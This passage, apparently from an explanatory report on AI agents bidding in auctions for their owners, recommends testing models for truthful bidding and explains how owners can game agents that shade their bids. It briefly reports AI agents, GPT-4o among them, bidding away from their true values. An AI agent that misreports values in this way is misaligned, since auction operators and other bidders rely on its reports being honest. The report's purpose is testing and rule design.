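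An operator should therefore test each model with the exact wording it plans to use, with paraphrases, and with values close enough for errors to change the winner. It should repeat the tests when an owner changes the model behind its agent. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that such a change could alter how truthfully agents bid without being visible in the trading protocol. A clock auction or a short explanation of why honesty is safe may help weaker models, but the operator should confirm this with the same tests.

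Penalties are a poor remedy for confusion. An operator that fined bidders for every bid more than $1 from their true value would often fine GPT-4o for errors that gained it nothing. A clearer rule would help more and would make the remaining false reports stronger evidence of intent.

An agent's owner may also misreport. If an agent always bids 10 percent less than the value its owner gives it, an owner with a value of 9 does best to claim 10, so that the agent bids 9. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) analyses this incentive and shows that restrictions on an agent, such as a cap on its bids, can also create it. A test that supplies the agent's value directly would miss this, so the operator also needs to check the instructions that owners give.
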